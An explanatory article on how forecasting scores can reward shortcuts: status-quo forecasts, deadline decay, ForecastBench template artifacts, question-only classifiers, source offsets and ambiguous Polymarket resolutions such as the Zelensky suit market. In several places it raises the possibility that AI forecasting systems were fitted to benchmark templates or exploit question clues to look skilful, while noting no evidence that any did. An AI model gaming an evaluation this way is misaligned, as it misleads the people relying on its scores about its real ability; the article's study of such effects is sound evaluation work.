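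The score is part of the reason. Suppose a country has a 60% chance of no change in monthly deaths, a 25% chance that they double and a 15% chance that they halve. Count a doubling as +1 and a halving as −1, so the expected change is +0.1. A forecast of +0.1 has an expected absolute error of 0.45, while a forecast of 0 has an expected absolute error of 0.40, even though escalation is more likely than de-escalation. Under squared error, the forecast of +0.1 does better, with an expected error of 0.39 against 0.40. TADDA favours zero even more than absolute error does, because it adds a penalty for predicting the wrong direction, and a forecast of zero has no direction. Bracher and colleagues found that contestants often had an incentive to report smaller changes than they expected.

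So "no change" won partly because of the same scoring flaw that rewards someone who believes an event has a 30% chance for reporting 0. When the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, reporting 0 gives that person a smaller expected penalty than reporting 0.3. ViEWS's 2023–24 competition asked for a probability distribution instead of a single number, which lets a contestant put most of the weight on no change and still report a risk of escalation.

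### Why skilled forecasters start there

Tetlock's later research identified superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, describes how superforecasters tend to start with how often similar events happen, and only then consider the details of the case. For the minister, a forecaster would first ask how many ministers in similar trouble left office within a few months. If 5 out of 50 did, the forecast starts at 10%. The forecaster should then adjust it for news that would have distinguished those 5 from the other 45, such as the prime minister withdrawing support.

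The order matters because most of the details suggest change. People write questions about whether a minister will resign when newspapers are reporting many reasons for a resignation, and few articles give reasons why the minister will stay.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives an example from finance. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would stop raising interest rates. The company's superforecasters barely changed their forecast, because the Fed itself had signalled nothing, and they were right. In September 2025 they correctly forecast a change, putting the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market's probability was in the low 90s and that of an AI system the Financial Times was testing dipped below 90%.

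Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and chose both examples, so they are weak evidence of how often its forecasters are right. But they do show the same people predicting no change in one case and a change in the other. The second forecast gained very little over the market, since a market at 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, against zero for the superforecasters. Under the log score, the superforecasters would have received an infinite penalty if the Fed had not cut.

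### What the average score leaves out

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, asked about deaths from political violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in the year to 31 July 2023. The question's background notes listed 139 deaths for the previous year. No change was the right forecast, and the crowd's final probability was 0%. Ten weeks after the question closed, Hamas attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people in a day, and the war that followed killed tens of thousands. Someone who predicted no change every year could have an excellent average score over a decade and still give no warning in the year when people most needed it.

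An average score can hide the difference between a forecaster who gives warnings and one who never does. Suppose, for example, that five of 100 countries have a coup within the year. One forecaster gives every country a 5% chance of a coup. Another gives 15 countries a 50% chance and the other 85 a 1% chance, and four of the five coups happen in those 15.

| | 5% for every country | 50% for 15 countries, 1% for 85 |
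|---|---|---|
| Coups in the countries picked out | none picked out | 4 of 5 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0082 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0083 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0474 |

She was too confident in her warnings, since she had said 50% and coups followed only 27% of them. The penalty for this overconfidence almost exactly cancels the credit for her discrimination. If she had said 27%, she would have scored 0.039. But an aid agency that can prepare for trouble in 15 countries doesn't need her probabilities to be exact. Using her list, it would be ready for four of the five coups, compared with an average of 0.75 if it used the other forecaster's numbers and had to choose countries at random.

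Predicting no change is good judgment when forecasters have looked for signs of change and would have raised the probability of change if they had found any. It is a shortcut when they would have made the same forecast regardless. On a question where there were no signs and nothing changed, both approaches give the same probability and so earn the same score. To tell them apart without rewarding forecasters who always predict disaster, an evaluator has to choose questions where change is a real possibility before the outcomes are known.

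### Deadline decay

A forecaster can also improve a score by noticing that time has passed. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year and is equally likely to strike at any moment as long as it hasn't happened yet. The chance of a whole year without it is 0.8, and the chance of getting through a fraction r of a year without it is 0.8^r. If the event hasn't happened and a fraction r of the year remains, its probability is therefore

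1 − 0.8^r.

After nine months without the event, a quarter of the year is left. The chance of getting through that quarter without it is the fourth root of 0.8, or about 0.946, so the probability that it happens is 5.4%. The forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet, and nothing about its causes.

| Quiet months so far | Probability before the deadline | Brier score that day if the event never happens |
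|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.0400 |
| 3 | 15.4% | 0.0237 |
| 6 | 10.6% | 0.0111 |
| 9 | 5.4% | 0.0029 |
| 11 | 1.8% | 0.0003 |

When the status quo answer is "yes", the probability rises instead as time passes without a change. A record with an 80% chance of going unbroken all year has a 94.6% chance if it has not been broken after nine months.

Some tournaments score a forecaster's current probability every day a question is open and average the scores. Suppose two people both say 20% in January and never read the news. One leaves the forecast alone, and the other lowers it every day by the formula. If the event doesn't happen, the first scores 0.040 and the second 0.014, so the second looks nearly three times as accurate.

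The advantage is smaller when the other outcome is included. If the event does happen and the question closes that day, the person who kept updating does worse, averaging 0.716 instead of 0.640. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives an expected score of 0.154 with updating and 0.160 without. The gain is real, and the updated probabilities are correct if the rate is constant. But the gap between the two scores comes from how often each person visited the website, and over a few dozen questions on which little happened, it can easily look like a difference in insight.

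A forecaster has to understand the question to judge whether the risk is spread evenly over the year, as a constant rate assumes, or concentrated on one date. If the event is a court ruling due in December, nine quiet months are no reason to lower the forecast. Someone who has mechanically gone down to 5.4% can expect a Brier score of 0.181 that day, against 0.160 for someone who stayed at 20%. Using the formula without that judgment improves scores only if the risk is spread over the year in most of the set's questions.

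Deadline decay also makes a last-day forecast uninformative. The RAND crowd's 0% was its last forecast before the question closed, when deaths for almost the whole year were already known.

### Data-series questions in ForecastBench

Forecasters make most ForecastBench forecasts only once, so updating can't help there, but many of the questions, called dataset questions, are about whether a number will change. The others, called market questions, come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, and from the one run by RAND. The table lists the dataset question templates that Paleka and colleagues reprint, with the answer to each if nothing changes.

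| Data source | What the question asks | Answer if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED (political violence and protest) | More events in a 30-day period than the past year's 30-day average? | No |
| ACLED | More than ten times as many as one plus that average? | No |
| DBnomics (French weather stations) | Warmer than on the day of the forecast? | No |
| FRED (economic statistics) | Higher than on the day of the forecast? | No |
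| Yahoo! Finance | Share price higher than on the day of the forecast? | No |
| Wikipedia | Will a vaccine for a given disease exist? | No |
| Wikipedia | Chess rating at least 1% higher? | No |
| Wikipedia | Chess ranking as high or higher? | Yes |
| Wikipedia | Swimmer still holds the world record? | Yes |

Predicting no change helps a lot on some of these question templates and hardly at all on others. Share prices rarely close at exactly the same value twice, and the chance of a rise over a week is close to even, so assuming no change and answering "no" is little help. A question asked in July about whether the temperature will be higher in January can be answered from the season alone.

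The "ten times" template is the most lopsided. For the answer to be "yes", a country with an average of four riots a month would need more than 50, and a country with none would need more than 10. "No" will almost always be right, so hardly any forecaster can stand out. Yet users of conflict forecasts most want advance warning of a tenfold rise in violence.

Even the milder ACLED template favours "no", because violence comes in bursts. If a country has two riots in each of five months and 14 in the sixth, the average is four, and five of the six months are below it. A forecaster who knows this pattern can lean towards "no" without knowing anything about the country.

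Predicting no change becomes less reliable as the horizon lengthens. ForecastBench asks each dataset question about up to eight future dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. At a constant rate, a change with a 20% chance of happening within one year has a 0.4% chance of happening within a week and an 89% chance within ten years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Predicting no change works best on those questions.

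Conflict questions from ACLED make up a smaller share of what ForecastBench asks forecasters than of the questions it has in store. Paleka and colleagues' table counts the stored questions, of which 3,220 out of 6,402 come from ACLED. The benchmark draws an equal number of questions from each source, according to Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *ForecastBench*. The team's conference slides, ForecastBench (2025), give each round 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, plus 500 that combine pairs of questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis, reports 250 market and 250 dataset questions in August 2026, with ACLED still one of the five data sources. If the five sources still contribute equally, ACLED supplies about 50 questions, a tenth of a round of 500.

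### The dispute over what the benchmark measures

Good Judgment argues that dataset questions suit AI systems because the questions come with plenty of historical data, clear base rates and quick feedback. It adds that nobody would have hired superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month. Developers also now know the templates and data sources and can prepare for them. The benchmark has only yes/no questions, and it leaves out the teamwork and updating that superforecasters rely on. The human scores come from a single round in mid-2024, so today's AI systems are answering different questions than the humans did.

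The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, since these involve looking up data and establishing base rates. It puts more weight on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI had just become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute cautions that the statistical adjustment linking the 2024 human scores to today's questions grows less reliable over time, and says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

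Good Judgment replied that the line between the two types is blurred. The institute's own examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can approach both with a database. Dominus's figures also raise doubt about market questions, because half of them had a market price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If those prices are about right, they leave little uncertainty for a forecaster to reduce.

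The 2024 results suggest that dataset questions don't inherently favour machines. Karger and colleagues gave the same 200 questions to people and language models. On the dataset questions, the superforecasters' median forecast scored best at 0.118, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.138 and the general public's median at 0.153. Telling Claude the current value of each series, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, made no difference to its score on these questions. So a good score depended on something besides knowing the current values, and in 2024 the superforecasters had more of it.

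By July 2026, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's preliminary results. These systems may be better at forecasting data series in general, or developers may have fitted them to these particular templates. Good Judgment points out that developers have an incentive to fit the templates but gives no evidence that any did so.

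Conditional questions would be a harder test of understanding. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Knowing that crashes are rare doesn't answer this, because the question is about how much one event would change the chance of another. Earlier AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them.

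The institute also planned new dataset questions and a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. New templates would help distinguish between the two explanations for the AI systems' rise. A system should keep most of its lead when the wording and thresholds change if it has learned how economic and conflict data behave, but not if it was fitted to the old templates.

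## What can a forecaster learn from the question text alone?

An AI system fitted to ForecastBench's old templates would rely on question artifacts, the clues left by how a question was selected or worded. Researchers had already found this problem in natural language inference, a reading test that AI developers used heavily in the 2010s. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the system has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. A system that can't see the premise should do no better than guessing.

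In 2018 two teams trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used a simple classifier based on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a sentence. On SNLI, a Stanford dataset with more than half a million items, it got 67% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tried a neural network on ten datasets. It got 69% right on SNLI and did significantly better on six of the ten datasets than always giving the most common answer.

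The clues came from the workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one true sentence, one false sentence and one that might be true. Many used the same tricks. For a false sentence they added a word such as "nobody" or "never", for a true one they replaced "dog" with "animal", and for an uncertain one they added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged this, because the example the workers saw also contained "animals" and "to catch a stick".

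The same team checked how much the clues helped systems that read both sentences. The best of three systems got 93% right on the items that the word-matching program had got right, and 73% on the rest. It probably used the premise to reach 73%, but its overall score of 86.5% overstated its ability at inference.

Text written by language models contains clues of this kind too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that in datasets written by language models, classifiers can often guess the answer from the hypothesis alone. A classifier trained on one model's sentences also did better on other models' sentences than on the human-written SNLI dataset, so different models may leave similar clues. This matters for forecasting because researchers now use language models to write questions in bulk.

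### A classifier that saw only the question

A forecasting question has no premise, because the forecaster has to find the evidence. The equivalent test is to give a classifier only the question. Paleka and colleagues (ICLR 2026) ran this test with DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021 whose training data predates the outcomes.

Paleka and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the classifier on resolved questions and tested it on later ones. They balanced the answers to yes/no questions, so always saying "no" would score 50%. For questions with four options, the classifier also saw the options and had to pick the right letter. Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren had a language model write the four-option questions from daily news articles. Paleka and colleagues also rebuilt that set with a newer language model and better prompts.

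The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows the classifier's improvement over chance as a share of the improvement a perfect score would represent.

| Question set | Chance | DeBERTa's accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, four options | 25% | up to 80% | 73% |
| Rebuilt version, four options | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Metaculus, yes/no | 50% | 55% | 10% |
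| Manifold, yes/no | 50% | 59% | 18% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text instead gives an accuracy of over 80% for Dai and colleagues' yes/no questions, so it is unclear which kind of question the highest figure is for.

The question text helped little on the two forecasting platforms, where the classifier was right 59% of the time for Manifold and 55% for Metaculus. On a balanced set, a forecaster who is right 59% of the time, and says 59% or 41% accordingly, has a Brier score of 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. That is a gain of 0.008, and the same calculation for Metaculus gives 0.0025. The gains would be larger if the classifier could tell which of its answers were most likely to be right. The Metaculus result could also be luck, because an accuracy of 55% is two standard errors above chance only if the test has at least about 400 questions,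 and the appendix doesn't give the number.

Paleka and colleagues believe that the classifier learned shortcuts and did no meaningful forecasting. They are very likely right about the original news questions, because a small model with no news since 2021 could hardly have predicted such specific events so well.

The case is weaker for Metaculus and Manifold. Poliak and colleagues distinguished between background knowledge about the world and statistical quirks of a dataset, and a classifier can learn both from the same text. A classifier that gives a low probability to a new country joining NATO within a month may have learned that this rarely happens, which is a sound base rate. Balancing the answers across the whole set doesn't remove differences in base rates between subjects. Gururangan and colleagues listed the words that gave answers away, but no such list exists for DeBERTa, so we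 can't tell from its results whether it learned knowledge or quirks.

DeBERTa may also have learned some news during fine-tuning. For example, a training question about a party's nomination that resolved in June could help it answer a test question about the election in November. Paleka and colleagues say more generally that a model trained on past events carries information about them into its later forecasts.

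The experiment also doesn't show that larger models use these clues. A full forecasting system has other evidence and might ignore them, and Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated anyone's published results. An evaluator could investigate this by giving the large model only the question. The test might also reveal clues that DeBERTa, a weak classifier that scored close to chance, may have missed.

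### Why news questions give themselves away

One of Dai and colleagues' questions was whether, in the first days of November 2024, someone in Detroit would find a body in a trash can on one particular block of Omira Street, the 20400 block. The answer is "yes", although a sensible forecaster in October would have said this was almost certain not to happen. The question exists because a newspaper reported the discovery, as the level of detail suggests.

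The effect can be very large. Suppose there are 10 million possible events of this kind, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. A language model working from the news writes a question about every event that happens and about one in 10,000 of those that don't. That produces 10,000 questions that resolve "yes" and about 1,000 that resolve "no", so 91% resolve "yes". A forecaster who honestly reports a 0.1% chance every time has a Brier score of 0.91, while one who has noticed how the questions arise and says 91% every time scores 0.08.

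Reporters mostly write about things that happened, so the best default answer to these questions is yes, the opposite of what works on Polymarket. A newspaper might report that schools in Nevada have closed this week, but it is much less likely to report that schools in Washington haven't. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Dai and colleagues' questions are too specific for anyone to have asked before the event, though they admit this judgment is subjective. Another of their examples asks whether a recall of apple juice would grow to exactly 133,500 cases.

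Generating questions from news articles also leaves some questions out. If a company shuts down early in 2025, reporters write less about it afterwards, so a language model that generates questions from later articles is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue that autumn. Someone writing questions in 2024 could reasonably have included it, and the correct answer would have been zero.

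This can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose there are 100 questions, each asking whether a different company will close within a year, and five of the companies do close. One forecaster ignores the risk and says 0% for all 100. Another says 50% for ten companies in trouble, including the five that close, and 0% for the rest.

| | Says 0% for every company | Says 50% for ten companies |
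|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 100 companies | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Brier score, only the 95 survivors | 0 | 0.013 |

On questions written in advance, a forecaster who accounts for the risk that companies will close gets a score twice as good as one who ignores it. But if the questions are written from later news and leave out the companies that closed, the forecaster who ignored the risk gets a perfect score.

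In multiple-choice questions, the options can also give away the answer, because the right one comes from the article and the language model invents the others. An article might give a company's quarterly loss as $41.7 million, and the model might add $30 million, $50 million and $60 million as alternatives. A classifier could then learn to pick the unrounded number without reading the question.

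This would help explain why DeBERTa did much better on four-option news questions than on yes/no questions from the platforms. It also fits the habits researchers found in inference datasets. But the evidence is indirect, because Paleka and colleagues didn't report whether the classifier used the wording of the options, and the two groups of questions differ in many other ways.

### Deducing the answer from the date of the test

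Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 backtest that includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved "no". A forecaster who knows that it is 2025 and that the question has resolved can therefore deduce the answer without knowing anything about her health. The clue disappears if the test takes place after her hundredth birthday, because either answer could be known by then.

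More often, the deduction leads to "yes". One question in a dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues asks whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036. The question cannot resolve "no" until 2036, so if it has already resolved, the answer must be "yes".

Researchers make a distant deadline a clue to the answer when they collect only resolved questions. Suppose a platform has 1,000 questions with a ten-year deadline, and 30 of the events happen in the first year. A researcher who collects the resolved questions at the end of that year gets those 30, all resolved "yes", and leaves out the 970 still open. A classifier trained on such data can learn that a distant year in the question goes with "yes", without reasoning about the date of the test.

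Halawi and colleagues selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. According to Paleka and colleagues, at least 3.8% of these questions had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In a dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, whose questions resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

Even these shares can matter when two forecasters have similar scores. If a forecaster would otherwise average 0.20 on every part of a question set, the score improves by about 0.008 when the date reveals 3.8% of the answers, and by 0.02 when it reveals 10%. For comparison, PaLM 2's lead over the Google employees was 0.011. Comparisons between models and people are especially vulnerable to this effect, because people who made their forecasts while the questions were open didn't know which ones would resolve early.

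The deduction works only if the forecaster knows or guesses that the questions have already resolved. A test designer can prevent it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date, but this leaves fewer questions.

### Knowing where a question comes from

A question's source can also be a clue. ForecastBench's templates make the source easy to recognize, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) gives the share of "yes" answers for each type of dataset question. The last column is the score a forecaster would get by always giving that share as the probability.

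| Type of question | Resolved "yes" | Brier score of that constant |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED, more than ten times the usual violence | 0% | 0 |
| ACLED, more violence than average | 23% | 0.177 |
| Wikipedia, vaccine exists | 0% | 0 |
| Wikipedia, chess rating at least 1% higher | 1% | 0.010 |
| Wikipedia, chess ranking as high or higher | 68% | 0.218 |
| Wikipedia, swimmer still holds the record | 99% | 0.010 |
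| FRED, economic series higher | 42% | 0.244 |
| Yahoo! Finance, share price higher | 58% | 0.244 |
| DBnomics, French weather station warmer | 56% | 0.246 |

Kevin Murphy tested these nine numbers as a forecaster on 200 dataset questions from autumn 2025, and they had a Brier score of 0.174. His own system, which uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search and data tools, scored 0.139. The nine numbers therefore achieved about two thirds of his system's improvement over always forecasting 50%. Two competing AI systems, from Cassi AI and Lightning Rod Labs, weren't statistically distinguishable from the nine numbers on these questions. The nine numbers may have had a slight advantage, because Murphy writes in the text that he calculated them from earlier questions only, but in the table's caption that he used all the questions.

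His system also corrects its forecasts separately for each source. The correction works on log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it:

corrected log odds = a × (original log odds) + b + δ_s.

The numbers a and b are the same for every question, and δ_s is an offset for source s. He fits all of them to resolved questions, with a penalty that keeps the offsets small. If a is 1, b is 0 and a source's offset is −1, a 50% forecast from that source becomes 27% and a 10% forecast becomes 4%.

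An earlier version of the paper, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, shows how much this correction added. It scores forecasts with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. In the table, "hints" are the market price for market questions and the base rate for dataset questions.

| Forecaster | No correction | Same correction for all sources | Correction by source |
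|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, with hints | 73.4 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Full system, without hints | 69.4 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Gemini alone, with hints | 65.2 | 65.0 | 67.9 |
| Gemini alone, without hints | 59.9 | 60.1 | 63.4 |

Correcting by source made no statistically significant difference to the full system, adding 0.4 points with hints and subtracting 0.1 without them. For Gemini without search or tools, it added 2.7 points with hints and 3.5 without them, mostly on dataset questions.

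Even this gain is uncertain. The correction raised the score of Gemini alone, with hints, from 51.9 to 56.8 on dataset questions, but another table in the same version gives what appears to be the same uncorrected forecaster 59.6. The corrected forecasts also scored lower than the lookup table of nine base rates, which gets 58.3 on its own. In the later version, Kevin Murphy warns that his estimates may be optimistic, because he left out each forecast when fitting its correction, but forecasts on the same question for other dates could stay in the data.

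### Is correcting by source calibration or a shortcut?

Correcting a known bias is ordinary calibration. If a model regularly overestimates chess players' chances of improving their ratings, a forecaster who knows this should lower those probabilities. Applying the same adjustment to share-price forecasts would make them worse. Many of the base rates behind the offsets are also facts about the world that don't depend on who writes the question. For example, swimming records rarely fall within a few weeks.

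One reason to call the correction a shortcut is that it raises or lowers every forecast from a source without changing how that source's events rank by probability. Without the penalty, fitting the offsets makes the average forecast for each source match the source's share of "yes" answers in the fitting data.

Correcting a model's forecasts by question source can raise the discrimination term for the whole set and make the model look skilful, even if it has no information about individual events. Suppose half the questions come from a source with a base rate of 10% and half from a source with a base rate of 60%. A model that forecasts 50% for every question has no discrimination and a Brier score of 0.25. Changing its forecasts to 10% and 60% according to source gives a discrimination of 0.0625 and a Brier score of 0.165. The best constant forecast for the whole set, 35%, scores 0.2275.

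Something close to this happened with Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model that Kevin Murphy tested in a simpler version of his system. It submitted forecasts for only 6% of market questions, and failed attempts counted as 50%. The log odds of 50% are zero, so when every attempt at a question failed, the corrected forecast depended only on the source. Correcting by source still cut Kimi's gap to Gemini from about 12 points on the Brier Index to about 5.

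Testing a correction on different questions can help show whether it improves calibration or exploits a shortcut. In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Wang (2026) fitted corrections to ForecastBench questions that people had written in July 2024, then applied them to questions that language models had written for October 2025. The forecasts came from fixed rules that used historical data and market prices. On the later questions, the uncorrected forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1846. A single correction for all sources worsened the score to 0.1882, and separate corrections for each source worsened it to 0.2004.

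For each source, Wang also tried the forecasting method that had worked best in 2024. This scored 0.1949 on the October 2025 questions, worse than the 0.1876 from using the best single method for every source. A hand-written rule that chose methods by the kind of source, such as historical data for economic series, did better than both, at 0.1846. Knowing the source therefore helped when the kind of source gave a reason for the choice, but choices fitted to the 2024 questions didn't carry over to the October 2025 ones.

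This doesn't prove that the 2024 corrections captured quirks of the question writers. Wang fitted two numbers for any source with at least 20 questions, so chance alone could have produced bad corrections. Kevin Murphy's penalty partly protects against this, but he fitted and tested his correction on question sets only two weeks apart, so his test provides little evidence of how long the correction would keep working.

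An offset's meaning also depends on where the question comes from. For a ForecastBench template, it mostly reflects how often some measurable thing happens, and it should last as long as the template does. For a platform such as Polymarket, it also reflects what customers like to bet on and how the platform splits its questions. Correcting for the platform is a shortcut, because the system could give the same question about a bill different probabilities on Polymarket and Manifold, even though the bill's chances of passing would be the same.

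### Adding questions with the opposite answer

Dai and colleagues, and another team that included Paleka, tried to balance their news questions by adding copies with a detail changed to make the answer the opposite. An altered copy of the Detroit question might, for example, place the body on another street. Paleka and colleagues call this an incomplete fix and don't measure how well it works.

Balancing is probably better than deleting the questions that a classifier can easily answer. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of the word "no", which tends to appear in false hypotheses. If a designer deletes all the false hypotheses that contain "no", the word remains only in the other items and becomes a clue that a hypothesis isn't false. Deletion can also remove easy items that test real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

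One dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested used matched pairs of hypotheses. From "People raise dogs because they are obedient", its designers wrote one hypothesis in which dogs are obedient and another in which people are. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 50%, the rate expected by chance, but the best published system, which also saw the original sentence, did no better. The pairing may have removed clues from the wording of the hypotheses, or the items may have been too hard for the systems of the time.

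Altered news questions are harder to match to real ones, because a language model has to invent the new detail. If invented streets and dates look more ordinary than real ones, a classifier can learn the difference. If DeBERTa did score over 80% on Dai and colleagues' yes/no questions, as the main text of Paleka and colleagues reports, the altered copies did little to hide the answers.

A shortcut would remain even if the invented questions were worded exactly like the real ones. For example, a pair of questions might be about a body on Omira Street and a body on another street, with nothing in the wording to show which is real. A forecaster who judges each event to have a 0.1% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.499, because one of the two did happen. Someone who knows that one question in every pair comes from a news report can say 50% to both and score 0.25. Rewording the questions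 wouldn't help, because the clue is that anyone asked about a body on Omira Street at all.

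## How can resolution wording be exploited?

A forecaster who knows nothing about Omira Street can guess the answer from the question's wording. Even a correct prediction of an event can score badly if the official who resolves the question records an answer that doesn't match what happened. Under a proper scoring rule, the best forecast is the probability that the official will record "yes", which can differ from the probability that the event in the question's title will happen.

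Suppose a question is titled "Will the two countries sign a trade deal by 30 June?" and there is a 60% chance that they sign by then. The criteria count a deal only if the trade ministry also publishes the text on its website by that date, which it does in three out of four cases where the countries sign. The chance of meeting the criteria is therefore 45%. In another 15% of cases, the countries sign but the ministry publishes late. If the official resolving the question relies on headlines in a third of those cases and wrongly records "yes", that adds 5 points, bringing the chance of a recorded "yes" to 50%.

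| What the forecaster considers | Report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The deal only | 60% | 0.2600 |
| The deal and the criteria | 45% | 0.2525 |
| The deal, the criteria and the official's habits | 50% | 0.2500 |

The forecaster who judged the deal perfectly and stopped there does worst, and would have done better by saying 50% without reading the question.

An exporter who needs to see the text in June would benefit from knowing that the ministry publishes late, so this is knowledge about the world. Relying on the official's habit of following headlines is a shortcut, because it improves only the score and stops working when someone else takes over the job.

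### The suit and the invasion

In 2025 Polymarket's customers bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, "yes" required a photograph or video of him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June, with a "consensus of credible reporting" as the source. On 24 June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* reported that outlets including the BBC and Reuters called it a suit. Other people objected that he wore no tie and the pieces didn't match.

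Polymarket leaves such decisions to UMA, a blockchain project. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless another person challenges it within a set period. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) puts the period at two hours to two days and the share of challenged answers at about 1.5%. After a challenge, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and those who stake more tokens have more voting power.

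The suit question went through three votes. In the last one, 93.25% of the voting power went to "no suit" and 5.44% to "yes", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The question resolved "no" on 8 July after $242 million of trading. That figure counts every trade, so it is much more than the holders of "no" contracts gained. Some traders alleged that large token holders had manipulated the result. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) note in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied this.

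The best clue to how the market would resolve was an earlier ruling. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. A forecaster who knew this but nothing about Zelensky's plans would probably have beaten one who correctly predicted that he would dress up for NATO. Knowing the rules and precedents mattered more than judging the event, and few people outside the market needed to know how token holders would classify a jacket.

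Polymarket offered contracts on whether the United States would invade Venezuela by 31 January, 31 March or 31 December 2026. On 3 January, US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and took him away. The contracts paid only if US forces began an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", as quoted in Slashdot's *Polymarket Refuses To Pay Bets That US Would 'Invade' Venezuela* (2026). Polymarket decided that a "snatch-and-extract" mission didn't qualify, according to Boing Boing's *Polymarket refuses to pay $10.5 million in Venezuela “invasion” bets*, which relays a Financial Times report.

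The decision favoured holders of "no", although under the rule a later offensive could still have triggered the contracts with later deadlines. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’* mentions a trader with positions worth nearly half a million dollars who missed a large payout. Quartz reported one customer's complaint that Polymarket was redefining words at will.

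Close reading was part of the skill in this case, because a raid and an occupation are different events with different probabilities. Anyone planning for a war in Venezuela would want a separate forecast for each. Traders who bet on "invade" without reading further misunderstood what they were buying. But the criteria still left some doubt, because someone had to decide what the US government intended.

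The same raid paid off for people who had bet that Maduro would be out by 31 January. One account, less than a week old, had bet just over $30,000 and received $436,760, according to Fortune (2026). The payout led to suspicions of inside knowledge, which is a different way to win without judgment.

### Deadlines and late sources

When a deadline falls depends on the time zone. The suit question used US Eastern Time, according to *THE FRAUDULENT RESOLUTION OF THE POLYMARKET “ZELENSKYY SUIT” MARKET*, a complaint about the ruling. The 30 June deadline therefore fell at 7 a.m. on 1 July in Kyiv, and a suit worn there early that morning would still have counted. A careful forecaster should notice this, but it changes the probability only when the event is likely to fall within a few hours of the deadline.

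Timing causes most UMA disputes. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) classified 3,323 votes from before June 2026 and found that 53.9% ended in a ruling that the proposer had answered too early. Another 24.8% ended in "yes", 19.3% in "no" and 2.0% in "unknown". An answer rejected as too early may be correct a week later, so the large share of these rulings doesn't mean that deadlines often change the final result.

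An event can happen before a question's deadline and still not count if it is confirmed too late. In May 2026 Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy) sold some of its bitcoin before the deadline of a Polymarket question and announced the sale afterwards. Value The Markets' *Polymarket Faces Manipulation Allegations Over Bitcoin Betting Dispute* reports that the company sold 32 bitcoins and that Polymarket refused to count the sale because the confirmation came too late. Anyone who had correctly predicted the sale and bet on "yes" therefore lost. Traders sued over the "no" ruling, according to a news report that Liu and colleagues cite.

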